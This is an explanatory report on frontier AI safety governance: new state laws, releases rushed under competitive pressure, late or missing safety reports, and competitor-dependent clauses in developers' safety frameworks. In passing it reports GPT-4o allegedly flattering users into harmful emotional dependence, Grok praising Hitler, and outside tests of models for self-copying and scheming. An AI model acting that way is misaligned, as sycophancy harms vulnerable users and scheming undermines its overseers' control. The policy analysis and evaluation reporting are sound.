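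### What is binding and what is still a promise

| Duty | Where | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage systemic risks, by following the code or by other means | European Union | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it; send the state summaries of internal risks | California | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
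| Report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | California | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| Publish a framework, register, and summarise internal risks every quarter | New York | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical incidents within 72 hours; publish a transparency report with each new model | New York | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
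| Meet similar duties and undergo independent audits | Illinois | Large AI developers | Start of 2027 |

These laws apply even to companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, and a company can't withdraw from them. But the American laws don't cover developers whose models take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, however dangerous those models turn out to be.

The strongest Seoul commitment, not to develop or release a model whose risk is above the company's threshold, has not become a general rule in American law. California's SB 53 does not itself impose such a ban, and the National Law Review's list of duties under the New York act does not include one. In California, the promise becomes enforceable only if a company writes it into its framework. Several companies have since loosened their promises to pause. This may be partly because a firm promise now carries a legal risk, but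 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute put more emphasis on competition.

A company may also be able to keep two frameworks. SB 53 requires "a frontier AI framework" that covers the developer's frontier models, but that clause does not forbid a second, voluntary policy or require the legal document to be the stricter of the two. A developer could therefore limit the legal framework to commitments it is certain to meet and put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. It is unclear whether the attorney general could enforce promises made only in the voluntary document.

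A separate policy gives a company room to promise more than it would if it feared a lawsuit over every sentence. But a rival or customer who reads that the company will stop at a certain threshold has to check which document the commitment comes from. New York may make that easier to check, since a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks that companies submit.

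## Releases under competitive pressure, 2023–2025

A promise to test a model and report the results is hardest for a company to keep when a rival is about to launch something better. Between 2023 and 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of rushing safety tests or releasing models without the usual safety reports. The dates of the launches and reports are public, but most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from anonymous employees and the companies' replies to them.

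### Two early cases of waiting

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it feared that a race would lower safety standards. It also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the March release.

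Even with eight months, not every test of GPT-4 was thorough. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, early access to several versions of the model to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC found that it could not do so effectively. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

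By its own account, Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals' releases therefore influenced when Anthropic released Claude. The evidence for Anthropic's motives is its own statement, and a young company without a product may also have had practical reasons to wait.

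### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Fortune (2024) called the launch "preemptive". Two months later, the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people told the newspaper anonymously some members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

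A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which is responsible for these tests, confirmed that it had a single week to run them. He said this was long enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said the team had rehearsed in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the company's leaders had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. But the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, had been warned that it would have little time to study them.

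OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. It rates GPT-4o a medium risk overall, because the model's written arguments were just persuasive enough to cross the threshold for medium risk, and a low risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomy. METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, examined GPT-4o only after its text version was in public use. METR found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, and Apollo thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Their findings support the low rating for autonomy. The employees who complained had also expected the model to pass.

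The safety work also extended beyond that single week. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested versions of the model between early March and late June, focusing mainly on its voice features. OpenAI initially withheld some multimedia features to continue that work.

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was insufficiently tested and too risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), OpenAI replied that its process had been "deliberate and empirical" and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Safe use over a few months is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because the tests are meant to detect rare disasters, which usually would not occur in that time even if the testing had been careless.

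The explicit claim that OpenAI rushed because of Google comes mainly from lawsuits. The family of Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user, alleges that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google and so made proper testing impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team. In a press release about several other suits, the group claims that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week to get ahead of Gemini. The plaintiffs still have to prove these accusations. The Lines complaint also repeats the remark about the launch party that the Washington Post had published, so it is only partly independent evidence. Internal emails about the launch date would be stronger evidence, if the cases produce any.

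The plaintiffs say that GPT-4o flattered users and made them emotionally dependent, and that this led to harms including delusions and suicide. OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests instead covered hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Another week or two of the same tests would probably have missed the problem, but a test for emotional dependence might have found it. According to the system card, some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, and OpenAI planned to study this further.

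### DeepSeek's R1 and the date of o3-mini

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Altman called the new competition invigorating and added, "We will pull up some releases," according to the technology site BGR. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward in response to R1.

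OpenAI's statements before DeepSeek released R1 weaken the apparent case that a rival forced it to release o3-mini early. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* points out that OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman thanked those researchers, said the final version was ready and promised it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it 14 days later. If R1 changed the date at all, it probably did so by days, and the outside testing seems to have finished before R1 appeared.

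Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, may be a better candidate for a release that was brought forward. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, before publishing its safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. R1 had been released 13 days earlier. But Altman did not name the releases he meant to bring forward, so the connection is a guess.

### From months to days

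In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its next model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and that sources attributed the speed to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. Windows Central quotes one tester as saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". After GPT-4o, OpenAI's spokesperson had said that the company would allow more time for testing in future.

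OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The two periods may not be directly comparable. The newspaper's six months for GPT-4 may include research and repairs, as OpenAI's own figure of eight months does, while the "days" were how long some testers had with o3. Automation could also reasonably explain part of the difference, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps much less when a test needs people. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had biologists and novices answer questions about biological threats with and without the model's help. In a study of persuasion, it surveyed participants again a week after they had listened to the model or talked with it, to see whether the effect lasted, and more computing power could not have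 shortened that wait.

A shorter test is worse if the company leaves something out, or if the results arrive too late to matter. Four questions help to tell the difference:

| Question | What is known about OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the same tests as before? | It reportedly ran its specialised misuse tests, which use fine-tuned models, only on older and less capable models |
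| Did it test the version it released? | Testers worked on checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development); OpenAI said these were almost identical to the final models |
| Could a bad result still change the release? | With GPT-4o it could, because of the fallback version |
| Could outsiders check the results before release? | ARC tested early versions of GPT-4; METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o after launch |

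The missing fine-tuned tests are the strongest evidence of a decline in quality. Models refuse many dangerous requests, so an ordinary test may understate what a model knows. For the biological tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a research version to answer without refusing. According to The Decoder, the safety report for o3-mini gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for the newer models. If OpenAI dropped this step as its models became more capable, its tests got worse, regardless of how long they took. OpenAI said in its defence that no common standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

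The complaint about checkpoints is weaker evidence of a decline. A former employee called the practice bad, but ARC's tests of GPT-4 had the same flaw during the period that critics now describe as careful.

### Late and missing system cards

It is easier to measure how promptly companies reported their results:

| Release | Launch | First safety document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | System card 87 days later |
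| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | System card some weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None; OpenAI said the model did not need one |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch; xAI published a card in August |

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Two weeks later, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. An expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report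 of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A longer report appeared in late June.

Transformer observed that a new image feature in ChatGPT had drawn attention away from Gemini's launch. But the timing of ChatGPT's release can hardly explain why Google had no model card ready.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the late release of Gemini's model card, its lack of detail, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government institutes had tested the model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* that Google denied any breach and said the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers.

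The accusation depends partly on what counts as a release. Google had labelled the model a preview, but the public could already use it. The passages that Google's critics quote from the Seoul text also set no deadline for a report, so a three-week delay is hard to call a clear breach. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because signatories promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google's statement about the UK institute came five months after the launch. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. For later models, those terms would settle what counts as a release and when a report is due.

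Google did not make the delay its normal practice for flagship models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model.

OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That position was at least arguable, because both the White House and Seoul commitments covered only the most powerful models. The case also shows how a company can narrow a promise by deciding which of its products the promise covers.

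Grok 4 is a clearer failure because xAI released it without publishing a safety report, or model card. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which let companies withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, but that exception hardly covers a whole report. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI models, noted the missing card at launch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI did not answer when asked whether a card existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

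Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Futurism reported that he acknowledged problems at Google and OpenAI too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could verify that the card was missing.

Users soon found faults that a safety report might have disclosed. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on political subjects, it searched for Elon Musk's views. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a meme in which it was called "MechaHitler". Days earlier, a previous version of Grok had used that name while praising Hitler, and xAI had apologised. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions and published the changes. These questions were so simple that xAI's testers must either not have asked them or not have acted on the answers.

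### What timing can show about cause

A release soon after a rival's is weak evidence of a response, because the companies release models so often. If four rivals each released a notable model every two months, independently of one another, the chance that at least one had done so in the week before any given date would be a little under 40 per cent. A launch the day before a rival's long-scheduled conference is harder to explain as coincidence. But OpenAI may have chosen the day for publicity, in which case the date would not be evidence of whether more testing had been planned.

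Other changes during this period may also have affected safety practices. The late cards of spring 2025 came soon after the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and signalled lighter regulation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. She may be right about both, but companies also had less reason to fear the government, and the dates of the cards are not enough to separate the two causes. At OpenAI, nearly half of the researchers working on the safety of highly advanced AI reportedly left in the months after the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, according to Georgetown Law. Those departures could have reduced safety testing regardless of competition.

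Deadlines can also make developers rush when they aren't racing a particular rival. William Saunders, who left OpenAI three months before GPT-4o came out, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok, so pressure over Grok 4 can't have made it drop the practice.

Showing that competition made a release less safe requires evidence that a rival's move changed the release date, that the new date displaced safety work, and that the lost work mattered. An OpenAI employee confirmed that GPT-4o's schedule compressed testing, but Google's part in setting the date remains an allegation. A rival's move reportedly changed o3-mini's release date, but there is little sign that any safety work was lost. The most useful evidence would be test plans written before and after the rival's announcement, but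 no company has published both.

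## Safety duties that depend on what rivals do

Launch dates seldom prove that a rival made a company cut its safety work, but some developers have stated in writing how a rival's conduct would change their own safety duties. These clauses take four forms: a company may lower a safeguard if a rival does, act only if all the others do, pause only when it is ahead, or stop competing and help a rival. In nearly every case, the company that wrote the clause also decides when it applies.

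### From OpenAI's charter to its 2025 framework

OpenAI published the earliest of these promises in its charter of April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with little to sell. The charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would negotiate the remaining terms case by case.

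Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023, bound the company almost regardless of what its rivals did. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

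The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a capability threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

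Google DeepMind added a broader condition to its framework in February 2025, days before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. It described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and presented certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", although the Seoul commitments contain no exception based on what rivals do.

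The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards in any area where another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. As METR quotes the framework, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI must first confirm the facts "rigorously" and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be doing so.

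These conditions make OpenAI's clause much stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival. But OpenAI can meet them only if it knows how well the rival's safeguards work, and the rival has little reason to tell it.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. An appendix then lists three situations in which competitors affect its duties:

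- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
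- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The third commitment can only raise standards, and it is the closest thing in any of these documents to a written race to the top. The other two are duties to delay, and neither applies when the race is close and some competitors have weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that everyone else is careful. Anthropic was roughly in that position in November 2026, when its newest model and OpenAI's were almost level.

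Anthropic's description of the change is also incomplete. Version 3.0 describes the previous policy as a promise to keep the company's own risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did, but the footnote in that policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of another developer. The rewrite therefore took competition from an exception in the policy to a central part of it.

Anthropic was also finding it harder to show that one duty under the old rules didn't yet apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had mitigated the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own.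 Anthropic published a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 anyway, so none of this shows that it rewrote the policy to escape the duty.

Another part of version 3.0 partly replaces the footnote. It covers cases where Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry but still goes ahead, partly because rivals' systems make much of that risk unavoidable. The policy calls this reasoning a marginal risk analysis. Anthropic's regular Risk Report must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve these reports. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that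 helps choose the board, must also approve.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the three competitor commitments unchanged, but also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The company introduced that language in April and called it a clarification. It makes clear that Anthropic may pause in a close race but doesn't have to.

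The revisions also changed the meaning of "highly capable", on which both duties to delay depend. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the threshold was met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling of the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if extra compute and better algorithms each normally improve models threefold in a year, the normal annual gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

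The July version also excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A later trigger also means the duties to delay apply later.

### Comparisons with what is already available

Rivals can also influence safety decisions at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon less directly, because these companies judge a model's danger against what is already available. According to METR, Meta's Frontier AI Framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model arguably doesn't meet that test if a rival's released model offers the same help. Microsoft gives its lowest weapons-risk rating to a model that refuses questions about weapons or answers them only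 with public information. Once someone has released an open-weight model that answers those questions, an assessor could argue that its answers are public information too. Amazon's comparison with existing tools has a similar weakness.

Meta also promises to restrict access to dangerous models and protect them from theft only as far as this is "commercially practicable". That condition doesn't mention competitors, but a company may be unable to afford as much security if its rivals spend less on it.

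xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions doesn't depend on rivals in this way. It counts what xAI's own model answers, so a careless release by another company leaves the result unchanged.

When a company measures a new model's risk against what is already available, its safety duties can loosen as rivals release more dangerous models, without anyone deciding to loosen them. If the company finds that its model adds no danger beyond what is available, it only has to record a lower risk. OpenAI, by contrast, has to announce when it uses its clause for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival.

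### Who decides, and on what evidence

| Kind of clause | Document | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the safeguard if a rival does | Anthropic's footnote, from 2024 | Anthropic | A rival has passed or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, endangering the world | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, including its own |
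| Lower the safeguard if a rival does | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | "Rigorous" confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The change itself, and information showing that OpenAI remains more protective |
| Lower the safeguard if a rival does | Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, 2026 | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust | A comparison with competitors' models and safeguards | The comparison and its role in the decision, with redactions |
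| Act only if all act | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google | Not specified | Not specified |
| Act only if all act | Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that it has contained the risk | No separate notice, but a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Pause only when ahead | Anthropic's duty when in the lead, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No separate notice, but a Risk Report every three to six months |
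| Stop and assist | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI, with terms to negotiate | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Not specified |

OpenAI must keep a safeguard when it is unsure about a rival, because it may lower one only after confirming that the rival is careless. Anthropic may go ahead when it is unsure whether it has a lead, since it has to delay only after it has clear evidence of one. Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

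Outsiders can check some of this judgement. Version 3.0 requires at least one independent review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't assess the report's conclusions. Later versions let the Trust request other reviews and require its approval of the reviewers. But these reviewers see Anthropic's data, and have no right to see the evidence OpenAI and Google hold about their own unreleased models.

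No outside authority enforces the appendix. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, and its board can change the voluntary policy after consulting the Trust. The company must publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

### An example with two companies

Letting a company cut its safeguards if a rival does so first can protect safety. Suppose companies A and B have both promised strong safeguards for their next models. If both keep the promise, each earns 3. If only one cuts its safeguards, it launches first and earns 5, and the other earns nothing. If both cut them, each earns 1.

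If developer A will keep its safeguards whatever happens, developer B earns 5 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them, so B cuts. If a clause lets A match B's cut, and A is certain to notice the cut before its own launch, B earns only 1 by cutting and so keeps its safeguards. If A notices only with probability *p*, B earns an average of 5 − 4*p* by cutting. This is less than 3 only when *p* is above one half, so with these payoffs the clause deters B only if A is more likely than not to notice in time.

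The same clause can make both companies lower their safeguards by mistake. Suppose companies A and B both have it, both are careful, and each reviews the other every quarter, with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has lowered its safeguards. If A makes this mistake, it lowers its own. B correctly notices and does the same. A then sees that B's safeguards are weak and takes this as proof that its original conclusion was right.

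If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company makes an error is 19 per cent in a quarter and 57 per cent in a year. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a careful company may suffer the same response as a careless one. Staying careful is now worth an average of 2.8 per round to B, so A must notice a real cut at least 55 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than its rival would limit how far a mistake about a rival could lower safeguards. Suppose two companies, A and B, both have that rule and start at 8 on a ten-point scale of safeguards. A wrongly believes that B has dropped to 4, and lowers its own level to 5. B sees this and drops to 6. Once A learns B's true level, it has to go back above 6. The decline stops, but only because A eventually gets accurate information. Anthropic's policy, under its old footnote, would have set no such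 limit.

A duty to pause only when clearly ahead can fail even if companies judge their positions correctly. If two companies are level, neither has to pause, even if each would prefer that both paused. A company that is ahead may overestimate its rival and carry on. Clauses that require everyone to act can also fail, because each company can wait for the others to go first.

### The defence and the objections

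Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as making its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the Risk Reports do require it to explain its reasoning.

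The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model refuses least. If one developer already offers that help to everyone, weaker safeguards at a second developer may add little harm.

The argument that a company can relax its safeguards when rivals lack them is weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself, because each company's system can fail separately. If two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 per cent, almost double the risk from one company. A company's carelessness therefore adds risk even when its rival is also careless. Even for misuse, the first company to release a dangerous capability can't argue that a rival has already released it, and the leading companies are the most likely to be first.

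Critics also object to the timing, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and companies knew in 2023 that they would have competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. In the second part of that analysis, he writes that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust its judgement.

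He sees some value in the regular reports and in giving several people and bodies inside the company a chance to object. But he argues that if a company's recommendations for the industry describe what safety requires, the company is by its own account doing too little when it does less. He thinks Anthropic should at least meet its own recommendations while it is in the lead. The clause for a company in the lead partly addresses this, but only if Anthropic accepts that it has a clear lead.

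Anthropic can fairly answer that a promise it expects to break is worth little, and that admitting this in advance is more honest. That explains why it removed an unconditional pledge, but not why it set the burden of proof for delaying so high. Anthropic could have promised to delay unless it had good evidence that a careless rival was close behind. It could then still have taken reckless competitors into account, but would have had to delay when the evidence was unclear.

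### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer is publicly known to have invoked any of these clauses by early December 2026. Anthropic came closest in November, when half of the condition for a company in the lead appeared to be met.

Anthropic's August Risk Report had estimated that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR examined the private version and other confidential data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned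 towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that readers can't assess the forecasts behind the decision. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

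Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended these redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The evidence a rival would need to judge whether Anthropic is ahead could therefore also help that rival catch up, which is a problem with using competitors' conduct as a condition. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

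A delay requires Anthropic both to meet the threshold and to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic has not publicly claimed to have such evidence. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, said that the company had activated part of its policy but did not identify which part. The most likely candidates are measures that Anthropic planned for this threshold regardless of what its rivals do, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats.

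Anthropic does not appear to have been acting under the appendix when it delayed its next flagship model, either. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said the company had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". That fits Anthropic's freedom to pause in other cases, which it had spelled out in April, better than it fits either duty to delay.

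OpenAI promised to disclose any adjustment under its 2025 clause, so the lack of an announcement is fair evidence that it has made none, unless it broke that promise. Google's condition doesn't require disclosure, so Google could have held back a safeguard under it without telling anyone. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it is the least likely to be clearly tested, because OpenAI would first have to concede that the rival was both closer to AGI and sufficiently careful.

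## Developers testing each other's models and sharing test results

A developer whose safeguards depend on a rival's needs to know what the rival's models can do and how well the rival protects them. It can test those models itself or rely on a government institute that tests both companies' models. Institutes often test models before release, but the only publicly known case of developers testing each other's models was in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already released.

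### Government institutes as a common tester

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024, after the American and British AI safety institutes had tested it together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biological research, and software and AI development. The institutes asked o1 questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, and had scientific experts review it as it worked. They gave OpenAI their findings before the launch and published a summary 13 days after it.

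The institutes compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither company had to give its competitor access to its systems for the comparison.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges, from a set of 47 (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 48% | 49% |
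| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The two hacking tests gave opposite results. The gap in the American test was only four challenges, 18 solved against 14, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. They also had to work around o1's trouble using tools. A rival that saw only one of the results could easily have misjudged whether OpenAI was ahead at hacking. The British institute did not publish its biology results, although biological weapons are the danger safety frameworks most often cover.

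### Access to unreleased models in 2026

In May 2026 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American laboratory now took part. However, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to join.

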